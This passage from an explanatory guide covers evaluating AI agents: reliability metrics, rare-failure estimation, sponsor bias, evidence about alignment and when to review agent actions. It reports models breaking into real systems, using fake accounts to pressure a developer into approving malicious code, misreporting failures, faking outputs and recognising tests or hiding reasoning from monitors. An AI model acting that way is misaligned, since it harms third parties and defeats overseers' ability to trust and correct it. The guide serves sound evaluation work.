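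Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning through several steps. In τ-bench's airline tasks, the agent handles customer service requests by changing bookings and issuing refunds. The researchers used only 26 of these 50 tasks because others had found errors in the rest. They ran every task five times and tried five rewordings of each.

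### Succeeding on every attempt

*Outcome consistency* measures whether an agent gets the same result each time it repeats a task. If p̂ is the share of runs in which it succeeds, its score for that task is

(2p̂ − 1)²

and its overall score is the average across tasks. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. The score is also generous when there are few runs. An agent with an even chance of success on every attempt ought to score 0, but with five runs it would average 0.2, since some of its tasks would go the same way four or five times by luck.

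Another score, pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task. If an agent has a 90% chance of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has about a 43% chance of succeeding on all eight (0.9⁸). If the shop team used that agent for a nightly stock update, it would more likely than not fail at least once in eight nights. A more lenient score, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, which for the same agent is almost 100% over eight attempts.

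Accuracy alone doesn't determine pass^k. Suppose another agent also succeeds 90% of the time, but always completes the same 90 of the 100 tasks in a test and always fails the other ten. Its chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks, is 90%. It would also be much easier to work with, because the team could find out which tasks it fails and give those to someone else.

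Rabanser and colleagues found a wide gap between what agents could do at least once and what they did every time. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

### Whether an agent knows when it will fail

After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was. To measure calibration, they grouped the tasks by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its success rate. *Calibration error* is the average gap between the two, weighted by group size. For example, suppose an agent is 90% confident on 60 tasks and gets 45 right (75%), then is 60% confident on 40 tasks and gets 24 right (60%). The gaps are 15 points and zero, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0, or 9 points, and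 the score is 1 − 0.09, or 0.91.

Good calibration doesn't necessarily help a team decide which work to check. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which fifth of its work is wrong. Discrimination measures how well confidence separates successes from failures, as the chance that a randomly chosen success had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Confidence assigned at random would score about 0.5.

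### How far reliability has improved

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the scores, covers the same 15 models. Accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability, the average of consistency, predictability and robustness, ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Averaging the five least accurate agents and the five most accurate ones shows where the difference lies:

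| | Five least accurate | Five most accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33% | 77% |
| Overall reliability | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Consistency | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Predictability | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Robustness | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Safety (scored separately) | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Reliability looks slow to improve partly because some scores had little room to rise. Robustness could gain at most 0.10, whereas accuracy could gain 67 points. Another way to compare the scores is by their distance from a perfect score. For the more accurate agents, this distance is about two-thirds smaller than for the less accurate ones on accuracy, and more than four-fifths smaller on safety, but only about a fifth smaller on consistency. The small gain in consistency is the best support for the researchers' conclusion.

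Much of the rise in predictability may come from higher accuracy rather than from agents getting better at recognising their own failures. If an agent claimed 90% confidence on every task and its accuracy rose from 33% to 77%, its calibration score would rise from 0.43 to 0.87 and its predictability score, which is the Brier score, from about 0.45 to 0.80. It would be no better at recognising its failures. The real agents' discrimination scores, which measure this ability, rose only from 0.60 to 0.67, and the most accurate agent scored 0.54, barely better than guessing. Three of the four agents with the highest overall reliability would have had better Brier scores if they had quoted their own average success rate every time.

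An overall reliability score can also make a weak model look better than it is. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page gives that model, one of the oldest tested, an overall score of 0.70 on τ-bench, although it completed only 20.5% of the tasks. Its robustness score was 0.98, because faults and rewording can't lower an agent's success rate much when it already fails most tasks.

The researchers left safety out of the overall score so that a good average couldn't hide rare but serious violations. But the safety score is also an average. It is calculated by multiplying the chance of a violation by the average severity of violations, then subtracting the result from 1. Low-severity violations have a weight of 0.25, medium 0.5 and high 1. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks. A team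 assessing an agent would also need a separate count of high-severity violations. On τ-bench, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, which would matter to a shop.

The safety scores also come from an AI judge and a small set of tasks. Running 26 tasks five times gives 130 conversations, and even if none contained a serious violation, the true rate could be over 2%. The researchers didn't test adversarial attacks, so a high score is no evidence that a model resists prompt injection. Neither benchmark resembles maintaining a live shop, and the researchers ran each one with only one harness. The newest models they tested include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced.

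### Testing models on an organisation's own work

A team can test models under conditions closer to its own by using work it already does. *How close is AI to taking my job?*, from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, argued for choosing tasks that people do regularly, seeing how well AI does them, and repeating the test as models improve. Epoch AI has since built a set of such tasks from its own work.

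*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports results for six models on Epoch's own tasks, graded by hand. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's general index, which combines many benchmarks. None of the six models met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task, though two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre.

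Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that each score in the October round is the share of requirements the work met, not the share of jobs a model finished acceptably. Only a score of 100% means that Epoch could hand over the task. Some requirements are much easier to meet than others. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. A report like that could meet most of its requirements and still mislead its readers.

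General indexes can miss differences between models in particular fields because they average over many fields. Benchmarks also tend to test work that is easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reported that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 166 to 164 on Epoch's general index but trailed it 164 to 167 on software engineering. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but they called it bad at software engineering. An organisation that chose a coding model from either overall ranking could easily have picked the wrong one.

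In-house tests have their own problems, mainly because they are small. The October round described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief* had 11 tasks in five areas. Each model received about as much context as a new employee would, and had one attempt at each task without human help. Suppose the gap between two models' scores typically varied by 25 points from one task to the next. Over 11 tasks, the margin of error on the average gap would be about 17 points. A difference as large as the one between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra would be only just distinguishable from chance.

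One attempt per task also can't show whether a model would do as well a second time. Eleven tasks provide almost no evidence about rare disasters, since a model that caused a disaster in 20% of tasks would still have about a 9% chance of getting through all 11 without one.

Epoch's choice of tasks also affects how to interpret its results. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing finished tasks keeps the test useful for measuring progress, but models could then fail every remaining task and still be able to do some of Epoch's work. A team testing models to decide what to delegate should include easy tasks, because it might delegate those first.

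The shop team could run both models on 40 old tickets and have a developer grade the fixes without knowing which model wrote them. If the models did equally well on 28 tickets, model A did better on nine, and model B did better on three, that would be only weak evidence that A is better, because two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time. The team could learn more by running each ticket several times and adding tickets of the kind it wants to delegate.

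Grading by hand is slow, but AI graders can't yet fully replace it. Hong found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that an AI judge has the same limitations as the AI workers it grades. GPT-5.5 produced a convincing image for a 3D design job, and a judge had to open the project and inspect the 3D model's geometry to discover that the image was fake. A judge that can't reliably use the design software won't do that. For the same reason, somebody at the shop should run each fix, including on unusual orders, instead of reading the code and the agent's description of it.

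### Estimating how often a rare failure happens

Testers can sometimes estimate a very small failure rate without running a model until it fails. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell and colleagues, 2026) does this for harmful answers, estimating how likely a model is to give one to each of 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. For some requests, a harmful answer appeared only after 10,000 samples or more.

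Their method, *importance sampling*, takes samples from a second model, called the proposal model, that gives harmful answers much more often. Testers then correct for the fact that the second model was more likely to produce them. If p(x) is the probability that the original model would write the answer x, and q(x) is the probability that the proposal model would, the estimate from n samples is

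estimated rate = (1/n) × Σ p(x)/q(x)

where the sum includes only the harmful answers.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 samples and the proposal model gives one half the time. With 1,000 samples from the original model, testers would have a 90% chance of seeing no harmful answers. With 1,000 from the proposal model, they would see about 500 harmful answers. Each would count as 1/5,000 of a harmful answer on average, so the estimated rate would be 500 × 1/5,000 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 10,000.

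The estimate is too low if the proposal model never produces some of the original model's harmful answers. If the original model gives two kinds of harmful answer, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the proposal model produces only one of them, the estimate will be about half the true rate. Nothing in the samples would reveal the mistake. Angell and colleagues say the method's main challenge is building a proposal model that fails in the same ways as the original.

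The estimate can also be unstable if a few samples have very large weights. This is a particular concern for agents, because small differences between the two models multiply over the many choices in a long session. And if the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 when the true rate of harm is 1 in 10,000, most of the answers it flags will be harmless.

The method also gives the risk for one fixed request, while users send many different ones. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) had earlier studied the chance that an input drawn from a known distribution would produce a rare output. In small models, they found that searching for such inputs and correcting the estimate for the search worked better than extrapolating from the model's internal values, and that both worked better than ordinary sampling. A team rarely knows the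 distribution of its future inputs precisely, and it also has to know what counts as a failure before it can search for inputs that cause one.

The correction is essential because finding one failure does not show how probable that failure is, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) stresses.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works without a proposal model. It starts many answers with the original model and periodically shifts computation towards the unfinished ones that seem most likely to end in the rare event. For example, testers might start 100 answers, each with a weight of 1/100, and split a worrying one into ten copies. Each copy then has a weight of 1/1,000, so if one ends in harm, it adds only 1/1,000 to the estimate. This should help most when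 a failure develops gradually. If it comes suddenly, after text that looks ordinary, testers won't know which answers to copy.

Developers also want to know what will happen at a much larger scale than they can test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues estimated, for each of many requests, the chance that it would produce an unwanted behaviour. They found that the highest of those chances rose predictably as the number of requests grew. In their model, each tenfold increase in requests multiplies the logarithm of the highest chance by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a 1 in 100 million chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in a million chance. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6, so the forecast continues:

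| Number of different requests | Highest chance for any one request |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 |

A model could seem safe in a test of 1,000 requests even if 100,000 requests would include one that is hundreds of times as risky as any the testers saw. Jones and colleagues' forecasts stayed accurate when the number of requests grew by as much as a thousandfold.

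The forecast assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as the tested ones and that the pattern in the test data continues beyond it. It would fail if customers started using the model for a new kind of work, or if attackers looked for the riskiest requests. A new model version would need new estimates.

Most customers can't use these methods themselves. Importance sampling requires the probability of each answer under both models, and developers don't always provide those probabilities. The shop team would have to rely on the developers, who also sell the models.

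### Who runs the test

A company can influence a comparison without falsifying anything, by choosing the tasks, harnesses and versions, and by deciding whether to publish the result. For example, in a prompt-injection test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 19% of the time when Codex had full access and 6% when its automatic reviewer was on. A rival product that let through 10% of attacks would have done better than Codex in the first setting but worse in the second.

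Each rate came from 72 scenarios run ten times each, for a total of 720 runs. If each scenario tends to succeed either every time or never, the margin of error on the 19% rate is about nine points instead of three.

When OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with other companies' models, it ran them all in one generic harness. The Center for AI Safety instead runs each model in the strongest commercial harness for its family, so buyers learn more about the products they would use. A shared harness can also suit one model more than another, as Liu and Han's tests of OpenCode suggest.

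Task selection can make equally safe models appear to differ in safety. OpenAI used tasks that testers had selected to provoke misbehaviour, which is a sensible way to find problems but can bias a comparison. For example, two equally safe models might each fail 100 of 1,000 possible tasks, mostly different ones. If testers keep only the 100 tasks that the first model failed, it will fail all of them when tested again, while the second will fail about ten. Testers can avoid this bias by selecting tasks without using any of the models in the comparison, or by selecting equally against all of them.

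Sponsors can also choose which results the public sees. If a company commissioned five comparisons between its product and an equally good competitor, it would have a 97% chance of winning at least one. A reader who saw only the winning result would think the company's product was better. A sponsored test is more convincing if the sponsor agreed in advance to publish the results whatever they were.

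Independent researchers may also depend on the companies they assess. OpenAI and Google gave the Princeton team compute credits, though not all the findings favoured the donors. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, were particularly well calibrated. More importantly, Princeton publishes its formulas and documents changes to its harness. Four readers independently noticed that an earlier formula for outcome consistency gave zero to any task with mixed results. A task completed four times out of five scored 0 instead of 0.36, so the preprint's consistency scores were too low.

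The team also found three ways that agents could access GAIA's answers, including through copies of the benchmark online, and closed them all before publishing the final results. An agent that looks up the answer can appear both accurate and consistent, so a test needs this kind of check even when nobody involved has a reason to favour one model.

Comparisons can go out of date before a team has time to act on them. In Epoch's October round, Hong and colleagues reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 65%. Less than a month later, the two models' successors were 17 points apart. If the tasks and grading stayed the same, a single update created a substantial lead, and the next one could reverse it. The shop team should therefore keep its 40 tickets and the graders' notes, so that it can repeat the comparison on each model's next version before giving it the old version's permissions.

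## Evidence about a model's alignment

The shop team can rerun old tickets to measure how often each model gets a fix right, but they learn much less about alignment this way. A model that is trying to do what the team wants would produce good fixes, but so would a model that happens to do what they want only in the conditions they have tried. The two may behave differently when conditions change, for example when nobody is watching or when the quickest way to finish a ticket is to break a rule.

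### What clean sessions show about intentions

Suppose the team thinks there is a 10% chance that model B behaves well only under familiar conditions, meaning sessions like the ones people have observed, and a 90% chance that it behaves well everywhere. Let s be the chance that the first kind of model slips in an observed session, and assume that the second kind never slips. After n clean sessions, Bayes' rule gives

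chance that B behaves well only under familiar conditions = 0.1(1 − s)ⁿ / [0.1(1 − s)ⁿ + 0.9]

| How often the first kind of model slips when observed | Chance that B is that kind, before | After 750 clean sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 sessions | 10% | Under 0.01% |
| Once in 1,000 sessions | 10% | 5% |
| Once in 10,000 sessions | 10% | 9.3% |
| Never | 10% | 10% |

A clean record changes the team's belief only if one kind of model is less likely than the other to produce it. In the last row, both kinds always behave well when observed, so even 750,000 clean sessions would leave the figure at 10%.

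Routine reliability is easier to learn about than a model's intentions. A model that misreads dates in one session in 100 will do so whether or not anyone is watching, and 750 sessions without a misread date almost rule out that error rate. But a clean record limits the likely failure rate only for similar sessions, and doubts about intentions mostly concern sessions unlike those in the record.

A model may behave well only under familiar conditions even if it has no plan to deceive anyone. Its training might have included thousands of coding jobs in which graders penalised careless deletions, but very few in which obeying an instruction meant failing the task. Anthropic calls this context-dependent misalignment in its *Risk Report* (2026), and assesses it separately from pervasive misalignment, which would affect a model's behaviour across a wide range of tasks. Ordinary sessions are much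 better evidence against pervasive misalignment than against the context-dependent kind.

### The case for learning from ordinary conduct

Some people would say that this example understates how informative a model's behaviour is. Developers train one network on many different tasks and reward broadly the same behaviour in all of them, so habits learned in one setting tend to appear in others. It would be odd for a model to follow instructions in hundreds of different jobs but ignore them in one unfamiliar kind. If so, the team should start with a figure below 10% and expect a badly aligned model to misbehave occasionally in ordinary work.

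The argument is reasonable, but it can remove only part of the doubt. Suppose half of the 10% stands for models that slip once in 100 observed sessions, and the other half for models that never slip when observed. The 750 clean sessions eliminate nearly all of the first half but none of the second, so the figure falls to about 5.3% and stays there however long the record grows. Disagreements about how much to learn from good conduct are mostly about how much of the initial doubt to assign to models that never slip when observed.

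Researchers can look for evidence on whether a model's ordinary conduct predicts how it will behave in unusual or serious situations. Ordinary conduct is a useful guide if the same models cut corners in daily work and in strange situations, and if mild versions of a fault appear before severe ones. It is a poor guide if a model's behaviour changes sharply when it has reason to think a situation is real, or if serious misbehaviour appears with no milder precedent.

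The 2026 incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests gave some support to both views. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both problems in earlier system cards, but its pre-release checks had not revealed anything as severe as the incidents. Someone who read those cards could have predicted the kind of misbehaviour and still badly underestimated its severity.

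A separate incident shows how much conditions can matter. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, it took actions outside the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At one point it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

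Because there were only 43 runs, the true rate under those conditions could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. A shop could not have discovered such a rate from its record of routine tickets, because none of them would have put the model in a similar position.

### What developers publish about their own models

A system card describes a model and the tests its developer ran before releasing it. A risk report uses those tests and other evidence to argue how dangerous the developer's models are. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues concluded that there was a very low, but not fully negligible, risk of models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic still rated this risk "very low" in February 2026 but raised the rating to "low" in August because of recent incidents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased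 Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

Anthropic deserves credit for changing the rating. But it did so because of evidence from accidents, even though it had tests designed to find such problems in advance.

The first of the August report's eight main claims about misalignment is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning an ability to undermine oversight without Anthropic noticing. Much of the remaining argument depends on this claim, because if a model couldn't hide severe misalignment, not having seen any is good evidence that there is none. Suppose Anthropic starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a model is severely misaligned, and finds nothing when it checks. That probability should fall to about 0.6% if the checks would catch such a model 95% of the time, but only to about 5% if they would catch it half the time.

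Anthropic says its own assessment has limitations, including that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects.

Anthropic's search for further incidents shows how hard it is to know what the checks miss. Its first search of its cybersecurity tests overlooked a set of transcripts in which Claude had internet access. In August, while collecting material for METR, staff found these transcripts, which contained the fourth incident, from January. In the later search of 481 million transcripts, Claude reviewed only the 9.2 million that an initial scan had picked out, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It is reassuring that this search found nothing new as severe, but a search that missed half of such incidents would still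 have about a 6% chance of finding all four known ones.

Developers also interpret their own evidence, sometimes under commercial and political pressure. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints from Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic. One is about a letter in which the company told Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later retreated from that letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

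Even a developer that isn't trying to make its model look good may not know what a good test score means. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful models might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether training made the models better aligned or only taught them to do well on those benchmarks. Users, including Greenblatt, have sometimes found models less well behaved than their system cards suggested.

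Cotra, who works on outside evaluations at METR, thinks companies' claims about safety are still too imprecise for anyone to verify. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of the underlying evidence, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. Readers could then also judge the evaluators, who might otherwise go easy on a company that hired them.

### When a model recognises a test

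Testers can deliberately create unfamiliar conditions, which should be much more informative than watching routine work. Suppose a model of the kind the team suspects would misbehave in 20% of well-designed tests. If model B took 20 of these tests and passed them all, the team's estimate of the chance that it is that kind of model would fall from 10% to about 0.1%, a far larger change than 750 ordinary sessions would usually justify.

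That assumes the model behaves in tests as it would in real situations. If it recognised nine out of ten tests and always behaved well in those, it would misbehave in only 2% of tests overall. Passing all 20 would reduce the suspicion only to about 7%.

In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment tests were, because the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. METR also noted some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

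METR also wrote that it would have been less sure of its conclusion if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is evidence from the model's ordinary conduct, on a scale that no single customer could match. Weeks of public use include many odd situations, so they are better evidence than 750 sessions at one shop. They are still weak evidence about situations that customers rarely create, such as the one in AISI's exercise.

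The same difficulty affects comparisons between versions. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about why newer models did better. The improvement could come from better training or from the newer models' greater awareness that they were being tested. This matters to customers because an improvement that depends on recognising tests might disappear in real use.

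Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that attacks a system only after correctly concluding that the system is fake may have done nothing its users would object to. So testers can't simply discard every run in which a model mentions a test, or count every such run as a pass. They can vary how realistic the same situation looks and see whether the model's behaviour changes, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 after the incidents.

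### Readings of a model's reasoning and internal activity

Models often write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors can read it for signs that a model has recognised a test or is ignoring an instruction. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, from tests of unreleased models, that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model can do more of its thinking unseen, a transcript with nothing suspicious in it is weaker evidence of good intentions.

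Lindsey's team at Anthropic works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. The team used to focus on explaining a network's mechanisms completely, by breaking them into parts people could understand. That proved difficult, and in December 2026 Lindsey announced that the team now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text is proving more practical. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that do this, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

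Readings of a model's internal activity are useful for investigating a model that has already misbehaved. When Anthropic wants to know whether a model believed its target was real, investigators can check the model's own explanation against a reading of the activity behind its decision.

A reading that finds nothing wrong is harder to interpret. Suppose a tool flags 60% of models that behave well only under familiar conditions and 5% of those that behave well everywhere. A flag would raise the team's suspicion of model B from 10% to 57%, and a clear reading would lower it to about 4.5%. If a model that behaves well only under familiar conditions slips once in 1,000 sessions, 750 clean sessions would lower suspicion slightly less than the clear reading does. But nobody knows the tool's real figures. Researchers can measure how often it flags models they have deliberately trained to misbehave,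 but a model that went wrong by accident might look quite different inside.

Customers can't do any of this themselves with a model whose weights are secret. The shop team would have to rely on what the developer or an outside evaluator chose to publish.

### METR's review and the limits of ability

METR reviewed Anthropic's evidence again in October, when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low for the models it had in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

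Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of the report. Those examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so an outsider who read only the public version could trust that monitoring too much.

This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but didn't remove anything, and its feedback led to minor changes that didn't affect the conclusions. Anthropic had also just agreed to closer scrutiny. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, Anthropic announced on October 15 that six METR staff would have nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team, and the company has no veto over the risk analyses they publish.

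Evaluators with greater access can't always give readers more evidence. METR's evaluators saw extensive private data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could publish their overall conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers.

Trust that depends on a model's limits weakens as the model improves. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being dangerously misaligned and, if it is, a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall risk is 1 in 2,000. If the next model is just as likely to be misaligned but would succeed 20% of the time, the risk rises to 1 in 100. To return the risk to 1 in 2,000, the developer would need safeguards that stop 95% of attempts, or evidence good enough to lower its estimate of the chance of misalignment from 5% to 0.25%.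 METR judged that the case for safeguards and alignment was the weaker part of Anthropic's argument.

The limits of what models can do are also becoming harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but didn't have enough difficult tasks to establish an upper bound on the model's abilities. It still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because of what Anthropic had told it. By November, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026), but it still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models had been low.

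A rating of "low" for catastrophic risk gives a shop very little evidence about whether model A would ignore an instruction to leave its orders table alone. To cause a catastrophe of the kind Anthropic assesses, a model would have to do many difficult things, such as corrupt safety research without anyone noticing, whereas deleting a table takes one command that every current coding model can write.

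### From one agent to a team of agents

Most of this evidence concerns a model working alone, but harnesses increasingly run several agents on one job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) examined why teams of agents can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem for someone else. Agents in teams checked less, and they more often ignored problems or passed them on.

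That could cancel the benefit of having more agents. Suppose an agent working alone checks the backup before 90% of migrations. If three agents each checked that often, independently of one another, only one migration in 1,000 would go ahead without a check. But if each agent assumed that another would do it and checked only 40% of the time, 22% of migrations would go ahead without a check, more than twice the 10% for an agent working alone.

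All three agents could be copies of a model that behaves well on its own. So if the shop has watched model B only as a single agent, it has little evidence about how five copies of B would behave overnight.

### Whether anyone can rank models by alignment

Public evidence can support some narrow rankings. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 more aggressive than the other models they tested, and agreement between a developer and a government body is better evidence than either result alone. But that ranking covers only one kind of cybersecurity exercise, and a customer can't assume the order would be the same for ordinary coding.

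Rankings of developers have weaker support. OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra produced fewer misaligned outcomes than other leading models came from OpenAI's own tests, in a harness that most customers don't use. Anthropic's risk ratings don't allow a comparison between developers either, because the company defines terms such as "low" itself and applies them to its own models. One of the models covered in August, which Anthropic calls Model 2, wasn't on sale.

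Outside evaluators are better placed to compare companies. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and could read the models' reasoning, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. It considered whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm inside the companies that built them. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the companies had a say in which non-public evidence it could use publicly. Differences between companies in the public report could therefore partly reflect how much each was willing to disclose.

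Even when models take the same tests, the results can rank their alignment wrongly if some models recognise more often that they are being tested. Suppose two models both misbehave in 6% of the tests they don't recognise and in none of those they do. If the first recognises 80% of the tests and the second 20%, the first will misbehave in 1.2% of all tests and the second in 4.8%. The first will look better aligned, although both would misbehave equally often when they didn't think they were being tested.

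For now, who developed a model is a poor reason to give it more autonomy than another. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing some training to improve safety after misalignment incidents, and AISI writes that developers can't yet guarantee that their models will always behave as intended.

The shop team could learn more from a narrow test of its own. It could write 50 tickets that are easiest to finish by changing a table the instructions say to leave alone, and give them to both models in a copy of the shop. If A changed the table in eight of them and B in one, that would be fairly good evidence that B respects such instructions more, since two equally obedient models would differ by that much only about 3% of the time. The evidence would be limited to instructions of that kind, and either model might recognise the copy of the shop as a test.

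## Rules for granting, widening and withdrawing autonomy

Approving an agent's actions by hand takes time, so a team has to decide which actions are worth reviewing. On average, a review saves more than it costs when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the action is harmful, d is the share of harmful actions the reviewer catches, L is the loss from a harmful action, and c is the cost of the review.

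### When a review pays for itself

Suppose that one in 10,000 of the agent's actions at the shop would do $50,000 of damage. The average loss is then $5 per action. If a developer whose time costs $100 an hour spends 20 seconds on each permission prompt, a review costs $0.56. Whether it pays depends on how attentive the developer is:

| Share of harmful actions caught | Average loss prevented per review | After subtracting the cost |
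|---|---|---|
| 5%, as late in the sessions of Anthropic's testers | $0.25 | −$0.31 |
| 13.6%, as among all the testers | $0.68 | +$0.12 |
| 59.6%, as in Yan's experiment | $2.98 | +$2.42 |

The reviews break even only if the developer catches at least 11% of harmful actions. At 5%, the shop would save money by dropping them, since the average loss per action would rise only from $4.75 to $5. That doesn't make the agent safe to leave alone, because an average loss of $5 over 500 actions a night comes to $2,500, which is far too much to pay for some bug fixes.

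The team could look for a better check. An automated check that blocked 89% of harmful actions, as auto mode's did in Anthropic's study, would prevent $4.45 of loss per action. A person who then read everything the check let through and caught 5% of the remaining harmful actions would prevent only another 3 cents.

Tighter limits on the agent would reduce L. If its account can't delete orders and the team can restore everything else for $2,000, the average loss falls to $0.20 per action, so even a perfect reviewer would save less than the $0.56 each review costs. The team then has a good reason to stop asking for approval, because the agent can do little damage. A low detection rate is a reason to stop relying on the reviewer, but not to let the agent act without approval.

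An agent's clean record can show that reviews cost more than they save long before it shows that the agent is safe. By the rule of three, 750 clean sessions put the upper limit on disasters at about 1 in 250 sessions, or 1 in 12,500 actions if each session has 50. At that rate, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of disasters prevents $0.54 of loss per review, slightly less than the review costs, but the shop would still lose an average of $200 per session.

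The formula has other weaknesses. Reviewers are more likely to miss rare dangers, so a safer model may lower d as well as p. An agent that asks a question at 2 a.m. may have to wait until morning for an answer, which adds to c. The formula also treats one loss of $50,000 as equal to 1,000 losses of $50, although the single large loss might close the shop. A team facing that risk should set L higher than the repair bill.

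### Rules based on the task and rules based on the model

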